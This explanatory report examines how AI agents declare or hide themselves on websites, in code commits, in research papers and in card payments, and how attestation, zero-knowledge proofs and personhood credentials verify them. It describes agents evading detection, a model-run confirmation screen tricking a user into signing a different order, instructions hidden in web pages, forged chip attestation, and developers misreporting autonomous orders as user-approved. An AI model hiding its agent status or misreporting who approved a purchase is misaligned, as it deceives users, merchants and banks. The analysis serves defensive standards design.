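If agents signed 90% of their visits, only 50 of the 9,550 unsigned visits would come from agents, or about 0.5%. A missing signature would then be fairly good evidence that the visitor was a person. However, those 50 visits would probably include the ones from agents with the most to hide, so a site that stopped checking unsigned visits would miss the agents it most needed to find.

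### Detecting undeclared agents

Sites and their security companies can also look for signs of an agent other than its developer's label. They combine the visitor's network address, the pattern of its requests and small differences in how its software sets up an encrypted connection. The connection differences probably help little with Comet, which shares most of its code with Chrome. Comet's behaviour might reveal more. For example, the Assistant has to wait for instructions from Perplexity's servers, which could leave a regular delay between clicks.

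Websites can detect some agents that don't identify themselves as agents. Amazon detected Comet's agent in August 2025 even though the agent sent Chrome's user agent string. Amazon also blocked Muse, which Amazon says doesn't identify itself. Neither case shows how many agents Amazon missed or how many people it mistook for agents.

Even a detector with a low error rate can mistake many people for agents. Suppose a site runs a detector on 10,000 visits that carry no agent flag, and agents made 500 of them. If the detector recognises 90% of agents and mistakes 2% of people for agents, it will identify 640 visits as agents', but people will have made 190 of those, or about 30%.

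| Visitor | Visits | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| Person | 9,500 | 190 | 9,310 |
| Total | 10,000 | 640 | 9,360 |

The detector correctly attributes 450 visits to agents and misattributes 190 human visits to them, so about 30% of the visits it attributes to agents come from people. If agents made only 1% of the visits, it would correctly attribute 90 visits to agents and misattribute 198 human visits, so more than two thirds of the visits it attributed to agents would come from people.

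A site can tolerate mistaking some customers for automated traffic if the consequence is small, such as an extra question before checkout. Closing an account or refusing a refund on the same evidence would punish many innocent customers. A second test will often misjudge the same people, which limits how much it helps. For example, someone who uses a screen reader or fills in forms with a password manager may look automated to both tests.

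In Becker's terms, a detector can make the chance of being caught very high, but false alarms limit how severe the penalty can be. If the only penalty is a block, the agent's developer can change the software and try again, as Amazon says Perplexity did within a day. A detector that catches 90% of agents this week may catch far fewer once developers adapt.

The same detector is much better at measuring how common undeclared agents are. It flagged 6.4% of the visits in the example. To estimate the true share, subtract the 2% false alarm rate and divide by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate:

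(6.4% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 5%.

A site could publish that figure, or compare it with the share of visits that carry a flag, without accusing any particular visitor. It would need to know both error rates, which it could measure by having known people and known agents visit.

### People posing as agents

On Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026 for AI agents, people posed as agents even though they were only supposed to watch. The site's posts attracted attention because machines had apparently written them, which gave people a reason to pretend.

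A person could easily pose as an AI agent on Moltbook by registering an "agent", receiving an access key and submitting posts with a few typed commands. The security company Wiz reported in February that Moltbook had no way to tell whether an account belonged to an AI or to a person with a script. Wiz had also found an exposed database with the keys to about 1.5 million agent accounts, which would have let anyone post under those names. About 17,000 people owned these accounts, an average of 88 each.

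Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, investigated three widely shared screenshots in which agents seemed to discuss talking in private. He linked two of them to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and found that the post in the third did not exist. Three screenshots are weak evidence about the site as a whole, but these were among those that had alarmed people most.

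Signatures would not have proved that an agent wrote a Moltbook post, because a person who holds the agent's key can sign one too. Some developers hope to use hardware attestation, a chip's signed statement about which software is running, to show that a program produced a message. Even then, the owner might have told the agent exactly what to write. Moltbook's label could not distinguish such a post from one the agent composed without instructions.

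### AI co-author lines in code

Programmers usually record their changes to software in Git, which stores each change as a "commit" with an author's name and a short message. Some AI coding tools add their own label to commits. Anthropic's Claude Code by default adds a line to the message that names Claude as co-author, and users can turn this off in the settings. The open-source tool Aider adds its name to the author field, and users can turn this off too.

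Whether a commit has an AI co-author line depends on the tool as much as on the programmer's honesty. Someone who copies code from a chatbot into an editor leaves no such line, but asking Claude Code to correct one spelling mistake may add one. Anyone can also type the line by hand. A count of co-author lines therefore reflects how often people used certain tools with certain settings, and is a poor measure of how much code AI wrote.

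Programmers have a reason to remove the line disclosing AI use when a project doesn't want AI code. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. Its reviewers would reject code labelled as AI-generated, but they may not be able to recognise competent AI code without the label.

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, accept AI-assisted code and ask contributors to label it, which gives programmers less reason to hide their use of AI. Their guidelines call for an "Assisted-by" line that names the tool. Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, so a named person with a reputation remains responsible if the code is bad.

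### Declared and detected AI use in cancer research

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) requires authors to disclose any use of AI when they submit a paper, and it has compared these disclosures with the results of an AI detector. It ran the detector, made by the company Pangram, on tens of thousands of abstracts, methods sections and reviewers' reports submitted to its ten journals between 2021 and 2024. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the results for earlier texts give a good idea of how often the detector wrongly flags text as AI-generated.

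In 2024, 23% of abstracts and 5% of reviewers' reports contained text that AI had probably generated, *Nature* reported in September 2025. Fewer than a quarter of authors who had used AI disclosed it.

Detector errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. If Pangram's detector were only as accurate as the one in the website example, the true share of abstracts would be about 24%, almost the same as the measured share. For reviewers' reports it would be about 3.4% instead of 5%, because false alarms make up more of the detections when true cases are rare.

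The gap does not measure how many authors lied. Some may have used AI only to improve their English and assumed that this did not count. Others may have feared that editors would think less of the paper. A detector can find AI-generated wording, but it can't determine how the author understood the question. Asking separately about translation, editing and drafting would remove some of that doubt.

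In late 2023, the AACR banned reviewers from using AI rather than requiring them to disclose it. Detections of AI use in their reports then fell by half, but by early 2024 they had more than doubled again. The ban evidently had some effect at first. That effect may have worn off because reviewers found that nobody was being punished, or because AI tools were becoming more popular everywhere.

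## Agent flags in card payments

Google, Visa and Mastercard have each designed a way for a shopping agent to identify itself when it buys something. Their schemes rely on digital signatures and registers of approved agents, which makes a flag much harder to fake than a User-Agent string. But an agent can still pay by card without using any of these schemes. Developers' and merchants' decisions to adopt them will depend largely on how banks treat flagged orders.

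### One purchase through AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open set of rules for messages between a shopping agent, the shop and the payment companies. Its central document is the mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Version 0.1 includes sample messages for buying a $120 pair of Nike trainers. If the user is present, the purchase goes roughly as follows.

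1. The user asks for the trainers, and the agent repeats back what it understood.
2. The shop's own agent prepares a cart with the final price. The shop signs the cart, which commits it to that offer.
3. The shopping agent gets a payment token, a stand-in for the card number, from the user's credentials provider, such as a digital wallet.
4. The agent sends the user to a "trusted surface", for example a confirmation screen on the user's phone, which shows the cart and the payment.
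5. The user confirms, typically with a fingerprint or similar check, and a secret key stored in the phone signs the mandate.
6. The agent passes the signed mandate to the credentials provider and the shop.
7. The shop's payment processor gets the card details from the credentials provider and asks the issuer to approve the payment.

The agent flag belongs in the last step. Version 0.1 defines two signals, one for whether an AI agent took part and one for whether the human was present, which "must always be shared" with the network and the issuer. But elsewhere in the document, the payment mandate, which should contain the signals, only "may be shared" with the network and the issuer, and the signals "may be appended" to the payment message. The sample payment mandate for the trainers has fields for the price, the token and the time, but none for either signal. A developer who copied it would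 send no flag and could still believe that the payment followed the protocol.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* handles the second signal differently. In "direct" mode, the user sees the finished order and signs it. In "autonomous" mode, the user signs an open mandate, which sets limits such as a maximum price and includes the agent's public key. The agent later fills in the details and signs the finished order with its own key. The recipient can tell the modes apart by checking whose key signed the order.

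This is better than a written flag, because an agent would need the user's key to pass off its own decision as the user's. But version 0.2 lets the recipient trust the user's signature either by checking a credential that belongs to the user or by relying on a list of trusted agent providers. With the list, the company behind the agent in effect vouches that its user approved the order, so "human present" is again a statement by the sender's side.

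The issuer may also never learn the mode. Version 0.2 lists the credentials provider, the network and the shop's processor as the companies that check the payment mandate, but not the issuer, which has to approve the payment and may bear the loss. The issuer therefore depends on one of the others to pass on the mode.

One rule in version 0.2 relies on the agent's good behaviour. After using an open mandate for one order, the agent must not use it for another unless it has received a rejection. If the user sets a limit of $300 and the agent spends $290 at each of two shops, each shop sees an order within the limit. The credentials provider could notice the second order only if it keeps track of the first.

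### Why no AI model may run the trusted surface

AP2 treats a shopping agent as a potential attacker because a language model can misinterpret a user's request or follow instructions that a criminal has hidden in a web page. The trusted surface must therefore run on conventional code, without a language model.

If a model did run the confirmation screen, it could show the user the $120 trainers while submitting a mandate for a $900 laptop. When the user touched the fingerprint sensor, the phone's key would sign the laptop order. Every later check would succeed, because nobody changed the mandate after the phone signed it, and the shop would have what looked like proof that the customer had approved the laptop.

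The user would then have trouble getting a refund. Version 0.1 lists the user-signed mandate as the key evidence against customers who dispute a purchase they really made. A victim of the laptop order would face the same evidence, much as British cardholders faced receipts marked "Verified by PIN" after a thief had entered the wrong PIN.

Even with AI kept out of the trusted surface, some agents control the user's entire browser and might press the "approve" button on an accurate screen. A fingerprint check would stop this, since the agent can't provide the user's fingerprint. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for passwordless sign-in, describes a biometric step of this kind in Verifiable Intent, a scheme from Mastercard and Google.

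Version 0.2 also lets one company play several or all of the roles, so the developer of the shopping agent may also run the trusted surface. A bank would then have to rely on the developer's claim that no model was involved in what the user saw.

### What Visa's protocol signs

Visa's scheme covers the agent's visit to the shop's website. The agent signs its requests using Web Bot Auth, and the shop checks the signature against Visa's register of approved agents. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) limits each signature to one shop's site and one type of action, browsing or paying, so a criminal who copied a signed request to one shop could not use it at another.

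The agent can also send information about the customer, such as an email address, a loyalty number or a reference to a card the shop has on file. According to the Legal Context Protocol, a third-party project, the agent signs these details with the same key it uses to sign the request. If that is right, the signature shows that the agent vouched for the email address, but not that the customer did.

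Visa says payment data are optional in the protocol. An agent could therefore identify itself to the shop and then pay with an ordinary card number. The shop would know it was dealing with an agent, but the issuer would find out only if the shop or its processor added a flag to the payment.

### What Mastercard's tokens and Verifiable Intent sign

Mastercard's agentic tokens, which only registered agents can use, solve more of that problem because they are part of the payment. As Fourez explains, the agent can enter a token into the standard card fields of a shop's existing checkout. Mastercard should be able to recognise the token when the payment arrives because it knows which tokens it has enabled for agents. A shop could not hide the agent's involvement by leaving a field blank.

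The token doesn't show how much the agent decided for itself. That information is in separate "purchase intent data", which includes whether the purchase was agent-assisted or autonomous, the basket and any spending limit. Without further proof, these are claims made by the agent's side.

Verifiable Intent is meant to supply the proof. Mastercard introduced it with Google in March 2026 and planned to build it into Agent Pay, its programme for agent purchases, over the following months (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). The draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (Mastercard, 2026), describes up to three layers of signed data, each containing the public key needed to check the next.

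| Layer | Signed by | Main contents | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | User's identity, last four digits of the card, public key of the user's device | About a year |
| 2, user approves the final order | User's device | Final order and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, agent decides | User's device | Limits on the purchase, agent's public key | 1 to 30 days |
| 3, only if the agent decides | Agent | Payment details for the network, order details for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

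In one of Mastercard's examples, a user asks for "a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Software can check the price and the shop against the signed limits, but it does not enforce descriptions such as brand, colour and size, which are only informational. If the agent bought a child's racket for $280, the signatures could still be valid and the purchase within the limits.

When the user approves the final order, the agent only forwards it and signs nothing. The signatures then prove that the user's device approved the purchase, but they do not record an agent's involvement. Determining whether an agent found the item would require other evidence, such as an agentic token.

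The specification leaves several hard problems to others, including how companies manage their keys, how credential providers join and how networks settle disputes. The whole chain depends on the first layer, so if a credential provider linked a thief's phone to a victim's card, the thief could produce valid signatures for the next year.

### Registers and draft rules

At first, each company will decide for itself which agents to trust. Under version 0.1 of AP2, shops, credentials providers and agent developers are expected to keep their own lists of approved partners by hand. Visa and Mastercard each started with their own directory, according to Lohe and Allen, so an agent has to register twice to use both.

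The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, criticised such practices in comments to NIST, the American standards agency. It listed "ad hoc allowlists, unsigned metadata, manual key registration, and weak revocation paths" among the failures that put agents at risk. Revocation means cancelling a key that is no longer safe. If 50 shops keep their own lists and a developer's key leaks, all 50 have to remove it. A thief can keep posing as the developer's agent at any shop that forgets.

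In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International launched a "Know-Your-Agent" framework to set shared standards for identifying and verifying agents, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). Each company will keep its own risk controls, so one network may still refuse an agent that another accepts.

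EMVCo, which manages the chip-card standard, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let companies in the payment chain see what the consumer authorised the agent to do. Merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange this information today. If the final version gives issuers access to it, they will no longer have to rely on another company to tell them whether the user approved the exact order or only set limits. Fourez reports that Mastercard is also contributing to a FIDO working group on how signed credentials could authenticate agents and consumers.

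### How many purchases agents make

Agent purchases are still rare. Hobart-Williams (*Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, 2026) reported in October that Visa had processed 281 billion transactions in a year but did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expected its agentic commerce business to remain "very small" relative to the rest of Visa over the next four quarters. Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners and expected to double that number within months.

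Mastercard cited an estimate in July that agents were involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, or 0.2% by value, so the average agent purchase would be about half the size of the average online purchase. The estimate covers "agent-mediated" purchases, which may include many that a person approved at the end.

When agents place four of every 1,000 orders, an issuer loses little by ignoring agent flags, so it has little reason to build systems that check them. The flags may also be more accurate in the early years than later. Visa's partners include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which have reputations to protect and would be easy to find. If their agents send accurate flags, that is weak evidence that a small developer joining in three years will do the same.

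### An ordinary checkout leaves no flag

Suppose two agents buy the same jacket from the same shop. The first is registered with Mastercard and enters an agentic token in the card fields. The second enters the user's real card number, expiry date and security code in the same fields. The second order reaches the issuer as an ordinary online purchase, with nothing in the payment message to distinguish it from one the user typed in.

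If the user is logged in to a shop that has stored their card, an agent can press "buy" without needing the card number. Version 0.1 of AP2 lets an agent skip the credentials provider when the shop already has the user's card on file. The shop then submits a normal stored-card payment, and the issuer learns about the agent only if someone adds a signal.

A token alone doesn't show that an agent made a payment, because shops and phone wallets also use tokens for people's purchases. More than 40% of the transactions Mastercard processed in the second quarter of 2026 used tokens, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power Agentic Commerce*. To tell whether an agent made the payment, the issuer needs to know whose token it is.

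Mastercard wants agents to use tokenised versions of the cards that consumers choose, which would preserve their rewards and payment preferences (PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026)). Security is a better reason for users to insist on a token than rewards, because an agent that never sees the real card number cannot leak it. Users can normally collect the same rewards when an agent types in the card number.

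Issuers could catch some of these orders by asking the user to authenticate. If the request goes to the user's banking app and needs a fingerprint, the agent has to involve the user. The fingerprint confirms that the user agreed to pay, but the issuer still won't know that an agent chose the jacket.

### A purchase made while the user sleeps

In one of AP2's examples, a user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they become available, for no more than $1,000. If the tickets go on sale at 3 a.m. and the agent buys them while the user is asleep, the payment message still has to show whether the cardholder or the merchant initiated the payment.

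A ticket purchase that an agent starts while the user is asleep doesn't fit well as either a cardholder-initiated or a merchant-initiated payment. Mastercard's 2022 definition of a cardholder-initiated payment requires the cardholder to be "actively participating", which a sleeping user is not. A merchant-initiated payment requires an earlier agreement with the merchant, but the agent started this payment, and the user may never have dealt with the ticket seller before.

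"Cardholder-initiated" is probably the better choice, because the order came from the buyer's side. The merchant had no agreement that allowed it to charge the card and did not choose the timing. An additional signal could then show that the user was absent. Mastercard's 2022 list has no value for a cardholder-initiated payment with the user absent.

The choice matters most in Europe. If the ticket seller marks the payment as merchant-initiated, the user does not have to authenticate, but a French issuer would expect a reference to an earlier agreement with that seller, which a first-time buyer does not have. Marking it as cardholder-initiated lets the issuer ask the user to authenticate. Version 0.1 of AP2 accepts that this brings the user back into the process, and the tickets may sell out before the user wakes up.

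It is unclear whether the fingerprint check from the night before could count instead, because European authentication must be linked to the details of the particular payment, a requirement AP2 calls dynamic linking. When the user approved a limit of $1,000, nobody knew whether the tickets would cost $640 or $980. An open mandate does not settle whether approving a maximum is enough, though a regulator could decide that it is.

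The seller can also change whether a purchase counts as cardholder-initiated. In another version of the example, the user gives the agent the same instructions, but three kinds of seat fit the request, so the seller refuses to choose and asks for the user. The agent wakes the user, who picks the seats and signs the final order, which makes the purchase clearly cardholder-initiated.

### Flagging or hiding a $100 order

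Suppose a merchant earns a $10 margin on a $100 order placed by an agent, and can decide whether the issuer sees a flag. If issuers decline flagged orders 5 percentage points more often, the merchant loses one more sale in every 20 flagged orders. Hiding the flag therefore earns the merchant an average of $0.50 more per order.

If the network also moves fraud losses on flagged orders from the merchant to the issuer, and fraud amounts to 0.5% of sales, flagging saves the merchant an average of $0.50 per order. The two effects then cancel out, and the merchant has no financial reason to prefer flagging an order over leaving it unflagged, or the reverse.

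Both rates are assumptions, and modest changes to them tip the balance.

| Margin on a $100 order | Extra declines if flagged | Fraud loss moved to issuer | Better for the merchant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5 points | 0.5% | No difference |
| $30 | 5 points | 0.5% | Hiding, by $1.00 |
| $2 | 5 points | 0.5% | Flagging, by $0.40 |
| $10 | 1 point | 0.5% | Flagging, by $0.40 |
| $10 | 5 points | 1% | Flagging, by $0.50 |
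| $10 | 5 points | None | Hiding, by $0.50 |

A software seller with high margins would thus want to hide the flag under the same rules that lead a supermarket to send it. A decline also costs the merchant less if the customer tries again with another card. If half of declined customers do, the first merchant in the table loses $0.25 to extra declines and is better off sending the flag.

The real decline rates could be higher or lower. AP2 warns that banks may hesitate to approve agents' purchases without clear evidence of authority and liability. Fourez says that agentic tokens improve approval rates, but he gives no figures, and Mastercard has an interest in promoting them. AP2 does not promise a liability shift, because it leaves each network to set its own rules. Without that shift, the merchant in the last row loses money on every flag.

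The agent's developer may prefer to hide the flag even where the merchant would rather send it. Suppose the developer earns a $2 commission on each completed order. Extra declines cost it $0.10 per flagged order, and it gains nothing when the network moves the merchant's fraud losses to the issuer. Merchants could correct this incentive by paying a higher commission on flagged orders. In the fifth row of the table, flagging is worth $0.50 to the merchant, so paying the developer an extra $0.20 would leave both better off.

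### Testing for hidden flags

Test purchases can expose missing agent flags as well as false gambling codes. A card network can order from a merchant through its own agent and check whether the flag reaches the issuer.

The merchant with the $30 margin gains $1.00 from each flag it removes. If it receives 10,000 agent orders a year and the network tests it every quarter, it can gain about $2,500 before a test exposes it, so a penalty above that amount makes removing the flags unprofitable. A merchant that removed half the flags at random would pass a single test half the time, but the network would catch it about 97% of the time with a batch of five test orders.

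The same method works on developers of publicly available agents. A tester can ask an agent to buy something with a test card and then check the flag in the payment record. Testers cannot do this with agents that companies build for their own use, and a developer might learn to recognise the testers' cards.

The obvious penalty for a developer is to remove its agent from the register, but the severity of this penalty depends on how much registration was worth. The developer could lose most of its business if shops welcome registered agents and turn others away. But if banks decline registered agents' orders more often than ordinary orders, the developer may be better off unregistered, since its agent can then type in card numbers as a person would.

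### Who would claim to be an agent

A liability shift would also tempt merchants to put the agent flag on orders that people placed. Suppose a shop loses 2% of its sales to fraud. On a $100 order with a $10 margin, a false agent flag would move $2.00 of expected fraud losses to the issuer and cost the shop $0.50 in extra declines, for a net gain of $1.50.

A network can prevent most of this by shifting the loss only when the payment includes an agentic token or a valid mandate. It already requires similar proof before it treats an online payment as authenticated. The shop could still build its own registered shopping assistant and send every customer through it. An agent would then take part in every order, even if it only submitted the order at the end, and the flag would be true but lose most of its meaning.

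Card thieves may want the flag too if issuers relax their checks on registered agents, as some banks did for chip payments. A thief who took over a victim's account could have a genuine agent place the orders, and the agent flag would be accurate even though the cardholder hadn't given the instructions. For this kind of fraud, AP2 relies on records of how the user signed in and approved the mandate, which are only as reliable as the credentials provider's checks.

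An agent developer may also want to claim that a human was present. If issuers trust user-approved orders more than those an agent completed alone, a developer on a trusted provider list could report autonomous orders as user-approved. A network could test for this by setting up an autonomous purchase and checking which mode the agent reports.

### Purchase protection for registered agents

Users have a reason to prefer registered agents if only those agents' purchases are protected. American Express introduced such protection in 2026. Lohe and Allen had earlier reported that the company would base its agent payments on Web Bot Auth.

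Suppose an agent buys the wrong item in one order out of 50, and each mistake costs the user $20 in return postage and other expenses. Protection against these mistakes is worth an average of $0.40 per order to the user. The user would lose that protection if the agent typed in a card number without a flag. Unlike a liability shift, which rewards the merchant, this protection gives users a reason to choose developers that register their agents. If enough users choose agents for that reason, the developer's gain could outweigh its $0.10 loss from extra declines.

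Protection also gives customers a reason to blame the agent for their own mistakes. A customer who ordered shoes in the wrong size might say the agent chose the size. If he approved the final order, his signed mandate would show the size he accepted. If he only set limits and left the choice to the agent, the record would show whether the agent had exceeded the price limit or used the wrong shop. The record might also include the size he asked for, but the automatic checks do not enforce it, so someone would have to compare it with the order.

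## Proving which software acted, or that a person did

A signature from a registered shopping agent shows whose key signed an order, but not which software was running or whether a person took part. Suppose Ana asks an AI agent to buy two concert tickets from a seller that allows two per person. The order arrives with a note saying that an agent placed it for Ana, but anyone could have written that. The seller could instead ask for proof that the agent was authorized, that particular software ran, or that a person was behind the order.

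### Credentials for an agent

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that each user's session with an AI system have its own ID, much as each aircraft has a tail number. The ID would include a unique identifier and information such as which company runs the system, the system's safety documents and any past incidents. If Ana's agent malfunctioned and kept sending orders, the seller could report its ID to the company, which could stop her agent without affecting anyone else's.

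The seller has to know that nobody changed the ID on the way, that the claimed author wrote it, and that it belongs to this agent. Cryptography can establish all of that, but the seller must still decide whether to trust the author. Even a trustworthy author's information can be out of date. Chan and colleagues noted that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card describing the model's abilities and risks. An ID linked to that card would have been genuine but partly wrong.

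An ID also doesn't show that Ana authorised the purchase. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, add her authority by using three linked tokens:

- A user token, signed by Ana's login provider (Google, for example), identifies her.
- An agent token describes the agent, which Ana or its developer has registered with the login provider.
- A delegation token, signed by Ana, authorises the agent, sets limits such as two tickets for at most $200, and expires after a set time.

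The login provider has good evidence that Ana logged in, but its only information about the agent may be what someone entered at registration. South and colleagues suggest that AI companies could act as login providers themselves. Each company would then vouch for its own agent.

Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar weakness in "agent cards", the files that agents publish to introduce themselves under Google's A2A protocol. A publisher can sign its card, but no third party confirms which model the agent uses or how it behaves. In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) propose that outside issuers, such as industry consortiums or certification bodies, sign claims about agents. An issuer that tests agents thoroughly would add real evidence. But if developers pay the issuer, it has the same reason as a payment-card acquirer not to examine its customers too closely.

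The limits on the agent's authority can also be wrong from the start. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), cryptography can stop an agent from passing on more authority than it received, but an AI model may have chosen the original limits. If Ana asks for "decent seats, not too expensive" and a model turns that into a $400 limit, every later check will enforce that limit. South and colleagues therefore want users to review such limits before they take effect.

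### How hardware attestation works

A developer could register a careful shopping agent and then use its key for a different program that buys tickets for touts. Hardware attestation is meant to expose this switch. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing the program inside.

1. When the agent's program starts, the chip measures it by computing a hash, a short string that changes if any part of the program changes.
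2. The seller sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The chip puts the hash and the random number into a report and signs it with a key derived from a secret in the hardware.
4. The seller uses the chip maker's certificates to check that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The seller compares the hash with the known value for the approved version of the agent.

NVIDIA uses a similar process for its AI processors. Its verification service combines the AI processor's report with one from the computer's main processor and checks both against known-good values.

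The known value is useful only if somebody has examined the program behind it. If the developer keeps the code secret and publishes only the hash, the seller can tell that the program hasn't changed but not what it does. The measurement also has to cover everything that shapes the agent's behaviour, because the same model with different instructions may buy different tickets.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated such comparisons to test how much they could catch. They checked each agent's model, one of its tools and its standing instructions against approved versions before letting it act.

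| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Different model swapped in | 0% | 100% |
| Tool replaced with a harmful version | 81% | 100% |
| Standing instructions replaced | 27% | 100% |

When attacks failed without the check, it was mostly because the AI model refused to go along. But the simulation compared values inside a single program instead of using signed reports from a chip, so the results hold only if the reported values are accurate. Nguyen and Husain also left out attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads. An approved agent could pass every comparison and still follow instructions hidden in a malicious web page.

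### Forged reports from genuine chips

In 2025, researchers published several attacks on these chips, all requiring physical access to the machine. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises one that used less than $1,000 of equipment, where earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The researchers recovered a key used for attestation by observing the traffic between an Intel processor and its memory, which let them sign reports for unprotected software. The key came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so installing every update would not have prevented the attack. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer.

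Intel repeats in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that the technology is not meant to resist such physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix. The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research.

The companies' position is reasonable for a bank that rents computers in a guarded data centre and mainly fears other software on the machine. It is much less reassuring for the ticket seller, because the one who gains most from a false report about an agent is often the agent's operator, who may own the machine and be able to open it undisturbed.

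Some attacks use only software and don't require opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracts a root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation of server chips.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, writes that the physical attacks exploit how the chips encrypt memory, which only new hardware can change. Until that hardware is available, Sakurai proposes checking who manages the machine. A cloud company would sign a certificate for each of its processors, and the seller would use the processor's unique identifier to match the certificate to the processor in the report. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD has one for registered cloud companies.

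These certificates could stop a tout from passing off a computer at home as one in a guarded data centre. But they make the seller depend on the cloud company as well as the chip maker, and Sakurai's design does not cover attackers who can reach the company's own machines. An honest agent on Ana's laptop could not get such a certificate unless a trusted organisation managed the laptop.

### Proving what a model produced

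A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret data in it. This works for AI models without a trusted chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) without disclosing them. When the model chooses Ana's tickets, the developer's software writes the calculation as a very large set of equations and produces a proof that they all hold. The seller can check that proof against the commitment, the input and the output. If the developer had used another model, it could not feasibly produce a valid proof.

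Allen and colleagues note that checking such a proof typically takes much less computation than repeating the calculation. They add that people often use "zero-knowledge" loosely for proofs that are merely short and quick to check. If the developer wants to keep its model secret, the proof must also hide the model's parameters.

Producing the proof is the slowest part. In 2024, zkLLM, a system by Sun, Li and Zhang, needed up to 15 minutes to produce one for a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof itself was under 200 kilobytes. If Ana's agent ran such a model 20 times between the first search and the checkout, the proofs could take five hours on the same equipment. Newer systems are probably faster, but the leading models probably have far more than 13 billion parameters.

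The seller could accept the order immediately and ask for proof later, before it releases the tickets. It could also ask for proof for one order in 100 and cancel any order whose proof fails. Either method would make the delay tolerable, though developers would have to store the details of every run in case the seller asks for proof.

A valid proof would show that a certain model, given a certain input, produced the text "buy two tickets in row F", but not who wrote the input. A person could choose row F, tell the model to repeat the choice and get a valid proof. The proof also covers only the model's calculation, so the seller would need other evidence that this output led to the order it received.

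### Passkeys and personhood credentials

The seller may care less about the software than about whether a real customer wants the tickets. A passkey is a secret key for signing in to one website, stored on a device or in a password manager. The site sends a random number, Ana unlocks the key with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and her device signs the number. A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to Ana's passkey approved the sign-in. It could have been a relative who knows her PIN or, with some password managers, a program. After she signs in, an agent in her browser can complete the purchase.

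Passkeys also do little to enforce a limit of two tickets per person, because a tout can create a new account with its own passkey for every two tickets. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about phone numbers, email addresses and hardware security keys, which are too easy to obtain in bulk.

One proposal is a credential that shows only that its holder is a person. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant, Ana, is a real person who has not already received one, perhaps by examining her passport or meeting her. When she buys tickets, her phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that she holds a valid credential and has not used up her allowance with this seller. The seller doesn't learn her name, and the issuer doesn't learn where she used the credential. An AI system could not enrol by itself because enrolment requires an offline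 step.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution controls access. The limit then applies to each issuer separately. If the seller accepts four issuers, a tout could enrol with all of them and buy eight tickets, which is still far fewer than the 2,000 that someone with 1,000 email addresses could buy.

Ana's agent could use the same personhood credential to show that a credential holder stands behind it, without naming her. The seller could suspend the credential if the agent broke the rules. That is a fairly heavy penalty because Ana can't easily get another from the same issuer, whereas the poker companies could just replace a false shop. South and colleagues' tokens also tie an agent to a user, but they normally identify the user to the seller.

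### A person who approves everything

If Ana's agent picks the concert, the date and the seats, and she approves its choice without reading it, every proof can still be valid.

| Proof | What a valid proof shows | What the seller still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation token | Ana's key authorised the agent within certain limits | Whether she read the limits |
| Hardware attestation | An approved program ran on a genuine chip, unless someone forged the report | Whether Ana wanted what it chose |
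| Proof of model output | A particular model produced the text of the order | Who wrote its instructions |
| Passkey | Someone or something with access to Ana's key approved the sign-in | Who chose the tickets |
| Personhood credential | The buyer used a real person's credential within its limit | Whether that person was present or chose the tickets |
| Agent tied to a verified person | A real person can lose the credential if the agent misbehaves | Whether that person supervises the agent |

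South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive frequent requests approve them without reviewing them properly, so more requests may lead to less supervision. The seller could ask Ana to type the date of the concert before paying, but her agent could tell her what to type.

Requiring a person for every approval slows down a large operation. Someone who takes two seconds per approval can do 1,800 an hour, so at a wage of $6 an hour each approval costs a third of a cent. That might discourage a spammer posting millions of nearly worthless comments, but not a ticket scalper who makes $50 on each ticket. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if one credential can verify unlimited accounts, much as bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out.

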